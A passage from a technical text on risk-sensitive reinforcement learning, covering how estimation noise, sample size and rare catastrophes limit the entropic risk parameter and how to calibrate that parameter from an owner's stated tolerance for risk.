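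The bias also accumulates through backups. If errors of size 5 recur in every backup, then at a sharpness of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 the loss of 1.25 per backup adds up to about 11. A designer who can tolerate a bias of b in one backup should keep

|η| ≤ 2b/σ²

For b = 1 and σ = 5 this gives 0.08.

These formulas assume independent errors. An error shared by all the actions shifts the operator's output by the same amount, whatever the sharpness. Errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian produce more bias than the formulas predict, so the sharpness should be lower.

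### Catastrophes missing from the sample

Suppose the values are exact but the agent has to learn the probabilities from experience. In the earlier example, a policy gets −100 with probability 0.01 and 10 otherwise. The chance that 100 draws contain no catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If they contain none, the estimated soft minimum is 10 at every sharpness, because every value in the sample is 10. The chance of missing the catastrophe falls to about 5% after 300 draws and below 1% after 459.

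If the catastrophe does appear, its frequency in the sample may still be wrong. The next table averages over all the possible samples of 100 draws:

| Sharpness | True soft minimum | Average estimate from 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.02 | 8.04 |
| 0.042 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.1 | −54 | −33 |

The estimates are too optimistic, and the error grows from 0.02 to 21 as the sharpness increases tenfold. At a sharpness of 0.1, the estimate is 10 in 37% of samples and −54 or lower in the rest, so the average of −33 is not a typical result.

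Sadana and colleagues derive the direction of this error from Jensen's inequality. The sample average of the exponentials is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so the expected logarithm of the sample average is below the logarithm of the true mean. On average, this makes the estimated risk too low for a loss and, because the sign changes, the soft minimum too high for a reward.

### How many samples an average of exponentials needs

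To estimate M_η from samples, we replace E[exp(ηX)] with the average of exp(ηX_i) over n draws. If we divide this average by E[exp(ηX)], each term becomes w(X_i)/p(X_i), the ratio of the outcome's tilted probability to its original probability. The estimate is accurate if these ratios average close to 1.

This is a special case of importance sampling, a method for estimating an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the required number of samples is roughly

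n ≈ exp(KL(w‖p))

where w is the distribution of interest and p the one that supplies the samples. The most difficult function to average, in the part of their theorem that proves this many samples necessary, is the constant 1. That is exactly the case of the average of exponentials.

Most of the average comes from outcomes that are typical under w. For these outcomes, log(w/p) is about KL(w‖p), so they are less probable under p than under w by a factor of about exp(KL(w‖p)), and it takes about that many draws from p to see enough of them. With fewer draws, the sample average is usually too low because the sample misses the outcomes that contribute most.

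Their theorem makes "roughly" precise. Let L be the divergence and let Y be an outcome drawn from w. With exp(L + t) samples, the expected error of the average, relative to its true value, is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(log(w(Y)/p(Y)) > L + t/2)

The bound is small once t is large compared with the usual fluctuations of the log ratio around L. A matching result shows that with exp(L − t) samples the estimate will probably be too low.

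For a Gaussian return with standard deviation σ, the exponential tilt can be worked out exactly. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(ηx) and completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same σ, whose mean has moved by ησ². The divergence between two Gaussians with equal σ is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Here that is

KL(w‖p) = (ησ²)² / (2σ²) = η²σ²/2

so the number of samples must be around exp(η²σ²/2). Solving for the sharpness gives |η| ≈ √(2 log n)/σ, the same threshold as for errors in action values. This is no coincidence, since n independent errors are also n samples from a Gaussian.

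The log ratio has a standard deviation of |η|σ, which is small compared with its mean of η²σ²/2 only when |η|σ is large. If |η|σ = 3, the rule gives exp(4.5), or about 90 samples. But half of the true average comes from draws more than three standard deviations below the mean, and 90 samples have only an 11% chance of containing such a draw, so the estimated soft minimum is typically too high by about log(2)/|η|. Allowing for one standard deviation of the log ratio raises the requirement to exp(7.5), or about 1,800 samples.

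Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn that the usual method of choosing a sample size from the variance often calls for far more samples than necessary. Take a return that counts heads in 100 fair coin flips. At a sharpness of log 3, or about 1.1, tilting lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/4. Their binomial formulas then give about 480,000 samples based on the divergence and about five billion based on the variance. Both figures grow exponentially with the number of flips, so the number of samples needed for a fixed sharpness rises steeply with the length of a task.

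### A more exact condition for rare events

The exp(KL) rule can greatly underestimate the number of draws needed to capture a single rare catastrophe. In the example, at the sharpness where the catastrophe has half the tilted weight, the divergence is 1.6, so the rule gives exp(1.6), or about five draws. Five draws include the catastrophe only about 5% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because its allowance for fluctuations is as large as the divergence itself when the tilted distribution has half its weight on a rare event and half on a common one.

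Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced the rule with a necessary and sufficient condition. Over a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, the ratio of the estimate to the true value tends to 1 exactly when w(Y)/p(Y) becomes negligible compared with n, where Y is drawn from the distribution of interest. They state the result for probabilities of events, but applying it to the event that includes every outcome gives the average of exponentials.

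In practice, this means looking at the outcomes with substantial tilted weight and checking how much the tilt has multiplied their probabilities. For the catastrophe:

| Sharpness | exp(KL) | Tilted weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.042 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 100 |

The number of draws has to be much larger than the value in the last column. At a sharpness of 0.01, the catastrophe has so little weight that missing it changes the estimate by only 2 points. For any outcome x, the ratio is exp(η(x − M_η)), so it grows exponentially with the sharpness and with the distance between the outcome and the soft minimum.

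The weights in a sample can show that an estimate depends on too few draws, but not that the sample missed a rare outcome. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends monitoring an estimate with an effective sample size, which is n divided by the exponential of the divergence between the normalised weights and equal ones. At a sharpness of 0.1, a sample of 100 with one catastrophe has an effective size of 1.02, which shows that the estimate depends on one draw. A sample without a catastrophe has 100 equal weights and an effective size of 100, so it looks perfectly reliable. A low effective size is therefore a good reason to reduce the sharpness, but a high one doesn't justify raising it.

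### Correcting the optimistic bias

Sadana and colleagues measured the bias in their insurance problem with gamma-distributed losses. They drew samples of 50 to 500 losses, repeated this 10,000 times for each setting, and compared the estimated premiums with the exact ones. The exact premium rises from 2.4 at a sharpness of 0 to 3.3 at a sharpness of 2. More risk-averse insurers underestimated the premium significantly, even with 500 losses per sample.

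The gamma distribution also shows why 500 samples aren't enough. A loss above 6 has a probability of about one in 4,500, so a sample of 500 contains one only about 10% of the time. Yet at a sharpness of 2, such losses contribute 17% of the average of exponentials. The divergence is 2.7, and exp(2.7) is only 15, so the rule based on the divergence underestimates the sample size needed here. The variance of the normalised exponential is about 200 million, and a sample size based on it would run to billions.

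Their correction works in steps:

1. Fit a distribution to the observed losses.
2. Draw many artificial datasets from it, each as large as the real one.
3. Compute the entropic risk of each dataset and compare it with the exact risk of the fitted distribution.
4. Add the typical shortfall, measured by the median, to the estimate from the real data.

The choice of distribution in step 1 is critical. Resampling the original data can't produce a loss larger than any already observed, and the researchers found that an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit didn't correct the bias adequately either. They therefore used mixtures of Gaussians, which have a simple formula for the entropic risk. One version chooses the mixture to reproduce the distribution of the risk estimate. Another, which needs less computation, reserves one component for the tail.

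The correction also improved decisions. An insurer who designs a contract from data usually chooses how much to distrust those data by testing candidate contracts on held-out losses. If large losses are missing there too, the test favours contracts that are priced too low. With the corrected estimates, the insurer charged higher and more accurate premiums and had a lower risk on new data. The correction extrapolates the tail from the losses that did occur and does not recover the missing information. It is therefore plausible for insurance claims that vary smoothly in size, but would not help a robot whose data contain only successful deliveries.

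Training by gradient steps has a related problem. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that risk estimates from small batches share a bias. Averaging over many batches doesn't cancel it, so some error remains however small the steps are. Their algorithm tracks the bias with a separate, faster-moving estimate and subtracts it, which leaves only the random error that any stochastic method has. The second table in Thoppe and colleagues' version of Q-learning serves a similar purpose.

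### Bounds for learning a whole policy

The results above concern one average. An agent that learns a policy has to estimate such an average for every state and action, and errors in the values of later steps carry over to earlier steps. Theorists measure the difficulty by regret or sample complexity. Regret is the total value that the agent loses during learning by not following the best policy. Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The results below assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite number of states and actions. H is the number of steps in an episode, and 1/(1 − γ) takes its place when rewards are discounted.

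The first regret bounds for the entropic measure, from 2020, contained the factor exp(|η|H²) as well as a factor of about exp(|η|H). The known lower bound was exponential only in a multiple of |η|H. With H = 10 steps and a sharpness of |η| = 0.5, exp(|η|H) is about 148 and exp(|η|H²) is about 5 × 10²¹.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, traced the extra factor to the analysis and to an unnecessarily large exploration bonus. The older proof followed errors in the values themselves, and each backup could multiply an error by exp(|η|H). Over H steps this gives exp(|η|H²). Fei and colleagues worked with exponentiated values instead, for which the Bellman equation is

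exp(ηQ(s,a)) = E[exp(η(r + V(s′)))]

Here each backup multiplies an error only by exp(ηr), where r is the reward at that step. If rewards are at most 1, the product of these factors over an episode of H steps is at most exp(|η|H).

The bonus is added to the value estimates of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. In the older algorithms, it was proportional to exp(|η|H) − 1 at every step. Fei and colleagues made it shrink towards the end of the episode, when less reward remains to be earned. Keeping the old bonus in the new analysis would have left a factor of exp(2|η|H).

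Converting a regret bound into a sample complexity can give a poor result because it squares any exponential factor in the bound. If the average loss after K episodes is C/√K, reaching a tolerance of ε takes C²/ε² episodes. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, note that this conversion gives exp(2|η|H), which was the best guarantee available for an agent that learns from whole episodes.

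They reduced the exponent to |η|G_max, where G_max is the largest total reward possible in a single episode. Their algorithm uses tighter confidence bounds for the exponentiated values and stops as soon as those bounds are narrow enough. For a small ε their lower bound grows like

S A H exp(|η|G_max) / (η²ε²)

with S states and A actions, and the algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors and, for risk-seeking agents, a factor of at most exp(2η). Using G_max makes a large difference when rewards are sparse. If an episode has 1,000 steps but the agent can earn a reward of 1 only once, then at a sharpness of 0.1 the factor is exp(0.1) = 1.1, whereas exp(|η|H) would be exp(100).

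### Simulators, fixed datasets and other risk measures

If the agent can query a simulator for any state and action, it doesn't have to reach a state before learning about it. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* gave the first bounds for this setting, with the entropic measure applied at every step. The upper bound contained exp(2|η|/(1 − γ)) and the lower bound exp(|η|/(1 − γ)). In October 2026, Bahrami and colleagues removed the factor of 2 from the exponent by analysing the same algorithm more carefully. For learning the action values, the number of samples is now at most of order

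S A exp(|η|/(1 − γ)) / (ε²η²(1 − γ)²)

apart from logarithmic factors. This is larger than the lower bound only by the factor 1/(1 − γ)². For learning a policy, the upper bound has an additional factor, the smaller of S and 1/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 and a sharpness of 0.1, the improvement reduces the exponential from exp(20), about 485 million, to exp(10), about 22,000. At a sharpness of 1 the exponential is still exp(100), so no refinement of the polynomial factors would make the guarantee useful.

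Access to a simulator therefore doesn't remove the exponential, and neither does a fixed dataset. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* proves upper and lower bounds for agents that can't collect new data. Both are proportional to

exp(|η|/(1 − γ)) + exp(−|η|/(1 − γ)) − 2

once ε is small, and to a coefficient for how poorly the data cover the best policy. The coefficient is large if the best policy often takes an action that is rare in the dataset. The upper bound also grows in inverse proportion to the frequency of the state that the best policy visits least, but the lower bound doesn't. Whether rarely visited states really make the problem that much harder is therefore unsettled. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward where data are scarce, so it makes deliberate use of the kind of pessimism that noisy values can produce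 by accident.

Other risk measures don't always have the same cost. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study measures of the form

sup_c ( c + E[u(X − c)] )

where u is a concave utility function. In the interpretation for money, c is the part of an uncertain income X that the agent spends now. The family includes CVaR and, for risk-averse agents, the entropic measure. Their sample bound is proportional to the square of u(−1/(1 − γ)), the utility of the largest possible shortfall. For the entropic measure this is exponential, and it gives the older exponent with the factor of 2. For CVaR at level α it gives a bound for policy learning of order

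S A / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶α²)

which has no exponential. CVaR can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α, however bad the outcome is. The entropic measure has no such cap.

Mortensen and Talebi also prove that if the utility u is minus infinity for some losses, no finite number of samples is enough to guarantee a good policy in every problem. The hard minimum, which is the limit of the soft minimum at infinite sharpness, is an example because its utility is zero for gains and minus infinity for any loss. An outcome with an arbitrarily small probability can change the minimum, and no sample can rule out every such outcome.

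### What part of the exponential is unavoidable

The recent papers removed two factors, the square of the horizon and the extra 2 in the exponent, which came from loose proofs or inefficient algorithms. In the worst case, a factor exponential in the sharpness times the range of possible returns remains, and the construction behind Essakine and Vernade's lower bound explains why.

The agent has to choose when to leave a waiting state, which branches of a tree to follow and which action to take at the end. It then lands in either a good state, which gives a reward at every remaining step, or a bad state, which gives none. One combination of choices has a slightly better chance of success than the others. For a risk-averse agent, the probability of failure is set near exp(−|η|H), while the loss from failing is close to H. By the half-weight formula from the previous section, this is roughly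 the probability at which failure begins to dominate the soft minimum. Failure therefore matters to the agent's objective, but the agent has to run about exp(|η|H) episodes to see one.

No algorithm can therefore avoid the exponential factor if the objective is sensitive to events that rare. But a particular problem may not contain such an event. In the coin-flip example, the range of returns is 100, so at a sharpness of 0.1 the worst-case factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. The actual divergence is only 0.125, and a few dozen samples give a good estimate. An agent can rely on this if it knows in advance that its return is a sum of independent coin flips, but not if it has only observed a few dozen ordinary returns, since a rare catastrophe might not have appeared yet.

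The lower bounds also give little information about mild risk aversion. The lower bound for a simulator that Essakine and Vernade quote contains exp(|η|/(1 − γ)) − 3, which is negative when |η|/(1 − γ) is below 1.1. At γ = 0.99, it is negative for any sharpness below 0.011.

### The usable range

The agent's need to notice the catastrophe sets the lower limit on the sharpness, and noise sets the upper limits. The table gives these limits for the example, with a probability p = 0.01 and a gap D = 110. It assumes 100 equally weighted actions, one of them catastrophic, with errors of size σ = 5 in the estimated values, a tolerable bias of b = 1, and N = 1,000 observed returns.

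| Requirement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe has at least half the tilted weight | \|η\| ≥ log((1 − p)/p)/D | at least 0.042 |
| Value errors cause a bias of at most b | \|η\| ≤ 2b/σ² | at most 0.08 |
| The worst single error doesn't decide | \|η\| ≤ √(2 log n)/σ | at most 0.61 |
| The result doesn't hinge on outcomes too rare for the data | \|η\| ≤ log(N)/D | at most 0.063 |

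The usable range is therefore about 0.042 to 0.063. The upper limit, in the last row, comes from the half-weight formula with a probability of 1/N. Above it, a catastrophe of the same size with a probability below one in 1,000 could dominate the soft minimum, and a sample of 1,000 returns would probably not include it. This is a worst-case precaution, so a designer with good reasons to rule out such events can use the limit of 0.08 instead.

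With only 100 observed returns, the limit in the last row falls to 0.042, which leaves no range of usable values. The first and last rows are compatible only if N is at least about 1/p, so the sample must be large enough to contain the catastrophe. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3/p returns. The error rows can also eliminate the range. With σ = 7, the bias limit is 0.041, just below the required minimum of 0.042.

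The half-weight condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the agent only has to prefer a sure 5 to the risky policy, a sharpness of 0.024 is enough when the values are exact, and the bias limit then allows errors of up to about 9. A designer should therefore calculate the lower limit on sharpness for the decisions that matter before concluding that no sharpness will work.

### When the range is empty

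If bias from value errors is what limits the sharpness, more data help quickly. Averaging four independent estimates of each value divides σ² by four and so raises the limit 2b/σ² fourfold, from 0.041 to 0.16 for an initial σ of 7. Averaging helps much less if the estimates share their errors, as estimates from neural networks trained on the same data often do.

One can also add the expected bias, |η|σ²/2, back to the result. In the first example, this raises the estimate for the 100 actions from 8.8 to 10.0, which is correct, and the estimate for the four actions from 7.1 to 8.4, which is slightly too high. The correction requires a reliable value for σ and works best with many actions.

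A shortage of samples is harder to fix, because the limit log(N)/D grows only with the logarithm of N. Doubling it from 0.063 to 0.126 takes a million returns instead of 1,000. It is usually better to change where the samples come from. If the designer can start the agent in dangerous situations on purpose, each return X_i gets a weight W_i, the ratio of its situation's normal probability to the probability used in testing, and the estimate becomes

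(1/η) log[ (1/N) Σ W_i exp(ηX_i) ]

Suppose the designer can make the catastrophe occur in half of the tests. At a sharpness of 0.1, 100 such tests estimate the soft minimum of −54 to within about 1 point. With 100 ordinary draws, there is a 37% chance that the estimate is 10.

Dangerous situations are hard to find. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict failures from an agent's starting conditions. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier stages of its training, when it failed more often. They then tested the final agent mainly where the network predicted failures. Finding one failure of a simulated humanoid took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 under random testing. In a driving simulator, the median was 5 episodes, compared with 1,000.

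The same predictor can guide an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, as long as every starting condition has some chance of being tested. But the estimate can still be poor if the final agent fails in ways that earlier versions did not, because the predictor then directs tests to the wrong starting conditions. Beh and colleagues prove that targeted sampling is less dependable than ordinary sampling if it makes the event much rarer. They also give reasons to think that ordinary sampling may converge faster when both methods work, so targeted tests are most useful where ordinary ones can't reach the event.

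If the designer can't produce the catastrophe even in a simulator, the remaining option is to add it to the reference distribution by hand, using engineering judgment to set its probability. The agent's choice is fairly insensitive to errors in that probability. At a sharpness of 0.1, assuming a probability of 0.001 instead of the true 0.01 gives a soft minimum of −31 instead of −54, and the agent chooses the sure 5 in both cases. Leaving the catastrophe out gives a soft minimum of 10, so the agent takes the risk. When nobody can estimate the probability to within a few orders of magnitude, a rule that forbids the action is safer than any choice of η.

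## Setting the parameter from a stated tolerance for risk

A problem may allow only a limited range of values for the sharpness, such as 0.042 to 0.063, but the people responsible for the agent have to decide how much risk it should take. Hardly any of them could state that preference in units of 1/reward. They can more easily say which gambles they would accept, how to judge the worst 5% of outcomes, how far they trust the model, or which of several policies has the results they like best. Each kind of answer is converted to η differently, and the resulting values can differ by almost a factor of ten for the same problem.

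### A gamble the owner would just accept

Decision analysts call the temperature 1/|η| the risk tolerance, R. Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* describes a way to estimate R with one question, which it credits to Bob Clemen: what is the largest x for which you would still take a gamble with equal chances of winning x and losing x/2?

At that x the gamble is worth exactly as much as doing nothing, so with exponential utility

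½ exp(−x/R) + ½ exp(x/(2R)) = 1

Substituting y = exp(x/(2R)) turns this equation into (y − 1)(y² − y − 1) = 0. The only solution above 1 is the golden ratio, 1.618, so x = 2 log(1.618) R = 0.96 R. The answer to the question is therefore about 4% below the risk tolerance, which is close enough to use in its place in practice.

The designer then has to convert the risk tolerance into units of reward. Suppose one unit of reward stands for $50 and the owner of the agent would go up to x = $1,000. That is 20 units, so R is 20.8 and the sharpness is 0.048. In the running example (a policy that returns −100 with probability 0.01 and 10 otherwise, against a sure 5), the soft minimum at this sharpness is −13, so the agent takes the sure 5.

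Some people find it easier to think about losses alone. *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* reads R as the largest loss someone would risk at a stated probability, however large the possible gain. If the prize is unlimited, its term in the equation vanishes and what remains is p exp(L/R) = 1, or

R = L / log(1/p)

For a 1-in-20 chance of losing L, this gives R = L/3, which is the paper's example. If no prize would persuade an owner to accept a 1% chance of losing more than 100, the owner's sharpness is log(100)/100 = 0.046.

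Asking about several probabilities also tests whether exponential utility describes the owner's preferences. With R = 20, the largest acceptable loss should be 60 at a probability of 1 in 20, 138 at 1 in 1,000 and 276 at 1 in a million. An owner who answers 60 every time has a fixed limit in mind, and no value of η will reproduce those answers.

The method's weakness is that the answer depends heavily on the stakes in the question. In seminars described in SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), senior executives bid for the right to a coin toss with a prize of $200, and most offered $40 to $60. If $50 is the most an executive would pay, R is about $82. Taken literally, this value means the executive would turn down an even chance of losing $57 however large the possible gain, which is absurd for someone who runs a large company.

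Collins discusses the general form of this problem in *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet*. The least risk-averse person who turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth has exponential utility. By the formulas above, this person's R is about $1,100, so they would also refuse an even chance of losing $763, however large the prize. People who turn down small bets don't usually intend to refuse bets like that, so small bets are a poor guide to R.

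Questions about large stakes give much larger risk tolerances. Ronald Howard, who with a coauthor brought the entropic criterion into sequential decisions in 1972, later interviewed top executives about their companies' risk tolerance. According to Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, Howard typically found it to be about one-sixth of the book value of the firm's equity. For a firm with equity of $600 million, R is then $100 million, over a million times the value from the coin toss. At that tolerance, the toss is worth $100 to within a hundredth of a cent.

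A designer should therefore ask about gambles as large as the agent's own worst outcomes. But with R at the corporate figure of $100 million, a robot accident that costs $50,000 is so small relative to R that the robot should be practically risk-neutral. If the firm still wants a cautious robot, the reward probably leaves something out, such as injuries or lost reputation, and it would be better to add that to the reward than to approximate its effect with η.

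Setting the parameter this way also requires deciding whose tolerance counts. Smith describes a "subscription model", in which a firm declares its utility curve, perhaps in its charter, and people who choose to work for it or invest in it accept the curve. A similar arrangement could work for an agent with many users, provided they have a real choice about whether to use it.

### A tail level

Many owners would rather say that a policy should be judged by its worst 5% of outcomes. VaR and CVaR express this directly, but backups on the ordinary state can't optimise them. EVaR is a substitute that entropic backups can handle, and it follows from Chernoff's bound, which limits the probability of a return at or below T to exp(−|η|(M_η − T)). Setting the bound equal to α and solving for T gives

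T = M_η(X) − log(1/α)/|η|

The return is at or below this T with probability at most α. Every sharpness yields a guarantee of this kind, and EVaR is the best of them:

EVaR_α(X) = sup over |η| of [ M_η(X) − log(1/α)/|η| ]

In the dual form, EVaR is the lowest mean that an adversary can reach with a KL divergence of at most log(1/α). The CVaR adversary may multiply each probability by up to 1/α, which keeps the divergence within the same limit. The EVaR adversary can therefore make every change that the CVaR adversary can, so EVaR is at most CVaR, which is at most VaR.

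For a Gaussian return with mean μ and standard deviation σ, M_η is μ − |η|σ²/2. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives

|η| = √(2 log(1/α)) / σ

and an EVaR of μ − σ√(2 log(1/α)). With α = 0.05 and σ = 10, the sharpness is 0.245 and EVaR is 24.5 below the mean, compared with about 20.6 for CVaR and 16.4 for VaR. The true probability of a return more than 24.5 below the mean is 0.7%, so the 5% guarantee is a cautious one. The sharpness is also the highest that about 1/α samples can support under the exp(KL) rule from the previous section. That would be only 20 samples here, and allowing for one standard deviation of the log ratio raises it to about 230.

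The Gaussian case flatters EVaR. In the running example the gap is much wider:

| Tail level α | Best sharpness | EVaR | CVaR | VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.033 | −20 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.042 | −45 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | −74 | −12 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.063 | −90 | −45 | 10 |
| 0.01 | infinite | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Tail levels between 0.2 and 0.02 happen to cover the whole usable range. But an agent that maximises CVaR prefers the sure 5 only if α is below 0.22, while one that maximises EVaR does so whenever α is below about 0.97. When the main risk is one rare catastrophe, an owner who specifies "5%" will therefore find an EVaR agent far more cautious than they would expect from that figure.

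When α is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome, as in the last row, the adversary can make that outcome certain, and EVaR becomes the hard minimum.

### Searching over the sharpness

To maximise EVaR, a planner has to choose both a policy and a sharpness. *RASR* does this by solving an ordinary entropic problem for each of many values of η, subtracting log(1/α)/|η| from each result and keeping the best policy. The best value as a function of η can have several peaks, so a search that only climbs uphill might stop at the wrong one. The method therefore uses a grid,

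|η_k| = log(1/α) / (kδ), for k = 0, 1, …, K

where δ is the error the designer will tolerate and k = 0 stands for the hard minimum.

On this grid, the subtracted term takes the values 0, δ, 2δ and so on. If the ideal sharpness lies between two grid points, moving to the less sharp one adds at most δ to the subtracted term and never lowers M_η, so the loss is at most δ.

The grid can stop because the ideal sharpness is never very low. Tilting a return whose values span a range W costs at most η²W²/8 in divergence, and at a finite ideal sharpness the adversary has spent exactly log(1/α). Hence |η| is at least √(8 log(1/α))/W, and it is enough to take

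K ≥ √(log(1/α)/8) × W/δ

If α = 0.05, rewards span a range of 1, and γ = 0.9, then W = 10 and K = 62 gives an error of at most 0.1. If γ = 0.99, the same accuracy requires K = 612.

Each of these problems applies the entropic measure to the whole discounted return, so the sharpness is multiplied by γ at each step and the policy depends on time. *RASR* computes such a policy for T′ steps and then switches to the best risk-neutral one. The error from switching shrinks like γ to the power 2T′, compared with γ to the power T′ for continuing with an arbitrary policy. With γ = 0.9 and a sharpness of 0.5, switching to the risk-neutral policy after 31 steps keeps the error below 0.01.

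The paper tested the method on three small benchmark problems with uncertain transition probabilities. The scores are EVaR at α = 0.01, and higher is better:

| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVaR by grid search | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Entropic backups with constant η | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Risk-neutral method | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |
| CVaR with an enlarged state | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |

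The grid search naturally does well on the measure it optimises, but the paper reports that it also did best by VaR and CVaR in the two problems it plots. In the population problem, keeping η constant gave a worse result than ignoring risk, because the agent stayed too cautious about the distant future. A designer who starts from a tail level for the whole return should therefore let η shrink with the discount.

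Su and colleagues adapt the grid to tasks that end at random and have no discount. Returns in these tasks have no fixed range, so the algorithm finds the lowest sharpness by halving a starting value until the entropic value is within δ of the mean. Above that sharpness, it spaces the subtracted term evenly, as before. Their example is a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68, stops at a capital of 7 and can quit at any time. At a tail level of α = 0.2, the gambler never bets. At 0.4, the gambler bets 1 unless that would risk the last unit of capital. At 0.9, the bets are larger and some episodes end in ruin. Describing the behaviour at each tail level makes the choice easier to discuss with an owner than giving the level as a percentage.

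EVaR is also not time-consistent in sequential problems. If the agent recomputes its EVaR policy halfway through a task with the same α, it may get a different η and abandon its plan. The agent should keep the η from the start of the task, reduced only by the discount. That η doesn't carry over to another policy or environment. For example, the best η for a policy with no risk is infinite.

### How far to doubt the model

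An owner may be less worried about bad luck than about the model being wrong. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent describe a decision maker who distrusts a model and wants a rule that works well for a set of models around it. The entropic measure's adversary chooses among such models, and η determines how far from the original model it can go. But it isn't reasonable to worry about a model so different that the data would already have exposed the difference. Hansen, Sargent and Wang use this idea in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* to constrain the single parameter that controls the preference for robustness.

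The quantity they use is a detection error probability, the chance that a statistical test picks the wrong one of two models. To calibrate η with it, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. Pick a trial value of η, find the best policy and compute the adversary's tilted model.
2. Simulate many datasets from the original model and many from the tilted one, each as large as the real dataset.
3. For each dataset, guess that it came from whichever model makes it more probable, and average the error rates for the two models.
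4. Raise the sharpness if the error rate is above a chosen level, such as 10%, and lower it if the rate is below.

An error rate of 50% means the test does no better than guessing, and a rate near zero means the adversary's model is too easy to rule out.

For n independent Gaussian returns, the simulation isn't necessary. The adversary lowers the mean by |η|σ², which is |η|σ√n standard errors of the sample mean. The best test puts its threshold halfway, so an error rate of 10% requires half this distance to be 1.28 standard errors, and

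|η| = 2.56 / (σ√n)

With σ = 10 and n = 100, the detection criterion gives 0.026, about a tenth of the 0.245 that EVaR gave at α = 0.05. EVaR allows for a bad draw in a single episode, while the detection criterion allows for an error in the mean that 100 episodes might not reveal.

In the running example, suppose the estimate of a 1% catastrophe rests on 100 returns. If an adversary raised the probability to 5%, a test for the change would be wrong about 10% of the time, averaged over both kinds of error. The matching sharpness is 0.015. With 1,000 returns, the adversary can raise the probability to only about 2% at the same error rate, and the sharpness falls to 0.006. More data therefore raises the highest sharpness that the agent can estimate reliably but lowers the sharpness that doubt about the model can justify.

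Both values are below the 0.024 at which the agent starts to prefer the sure 5. The owner needn't accept the gamble, though, because someone who knows that the probability is exactly 1% may still dislike the risk without doubting the model. For a catastrophe that the model gives a probability of one in a million, 100 returns can't exclude a true probability of 1.6%, and the calibrated sharpness is 0.088. The method is therefore most cautious where the data are least informative, which is reasonable, but it also lets the adversary distort rarely visited states almost freely.

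A calibrated adversary can be used in two ways. In the example with 100 returns, the gamble's mean under the adversary's 5% is 4.5. An agent with what Hansen and Sargent call constraint preferences maximises the worst mean over every model within the adversary's divergence, so it takes the sure 5. This is the same as using EVaR at α = 0.96, since the adversary's budget is log(1/α) = 0.041. An agent with multiplier preferences keeps η fixed at −0.015 and adds the penalty on the adversary's divergence back to the mean. It values the gamble at 7.3, so it takes the gamble. A designer who reports only a detection error probability has not specified which preferences the agent has, and in this example the two kinds lead to different actions.

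Observed choices can't show whether a given η reflects aversion to risk or doubts about the model. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on work by Barillas and colleagues, explains that modest doubts about a model can have the same effect on choices and asset prices as very strong risk aversion. If an owner's answers imply an implausibly high sharpness, the owner may distrust the model. Better data should reduce caution caused by distrust, but not aversion to known risks.

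The main weakness is that the error level is a convention, and there is little reason to choose 10% over 5% or 20%. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, also ask how to carry such parameters from one environment to another. A sensible answer is to keep the error probability fixed and recompute η for each environment. This at least removes the dependence on the unit of reward, but it assumes that the owner's trust in a model depends only on how much data supports it.

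### Computing every policy first

The last procedure doesn't require the owner to specify a parameter. In the running example, as η varies, the agent takes the risky policy at a sharpness below 0.024 and the sure 5 above it, so the owner can look at these two options and choose. Marthe and colleagues extend this to whole decision problems by computing the "optimality front", a list of all the policies that are optimal for some η, with the interval of η over which each is optimal.

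The list is finite because comparing two policies means comparing two finite sums of exponentials in η, which are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of η. If rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, then with probability one each breakpoint changes the action in only one state at one time step.

Solving for the breakpoints directly is impractical, since a third policy may be optimal somewhere between any two known ones. Instead, the search uses a bound on how fast entropic values can change. If the best action leads the next best by ΔU at sharpness |η|, and returns span a range W, the action stays best until the sharpness has changed by at least

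|η| ΔU / W

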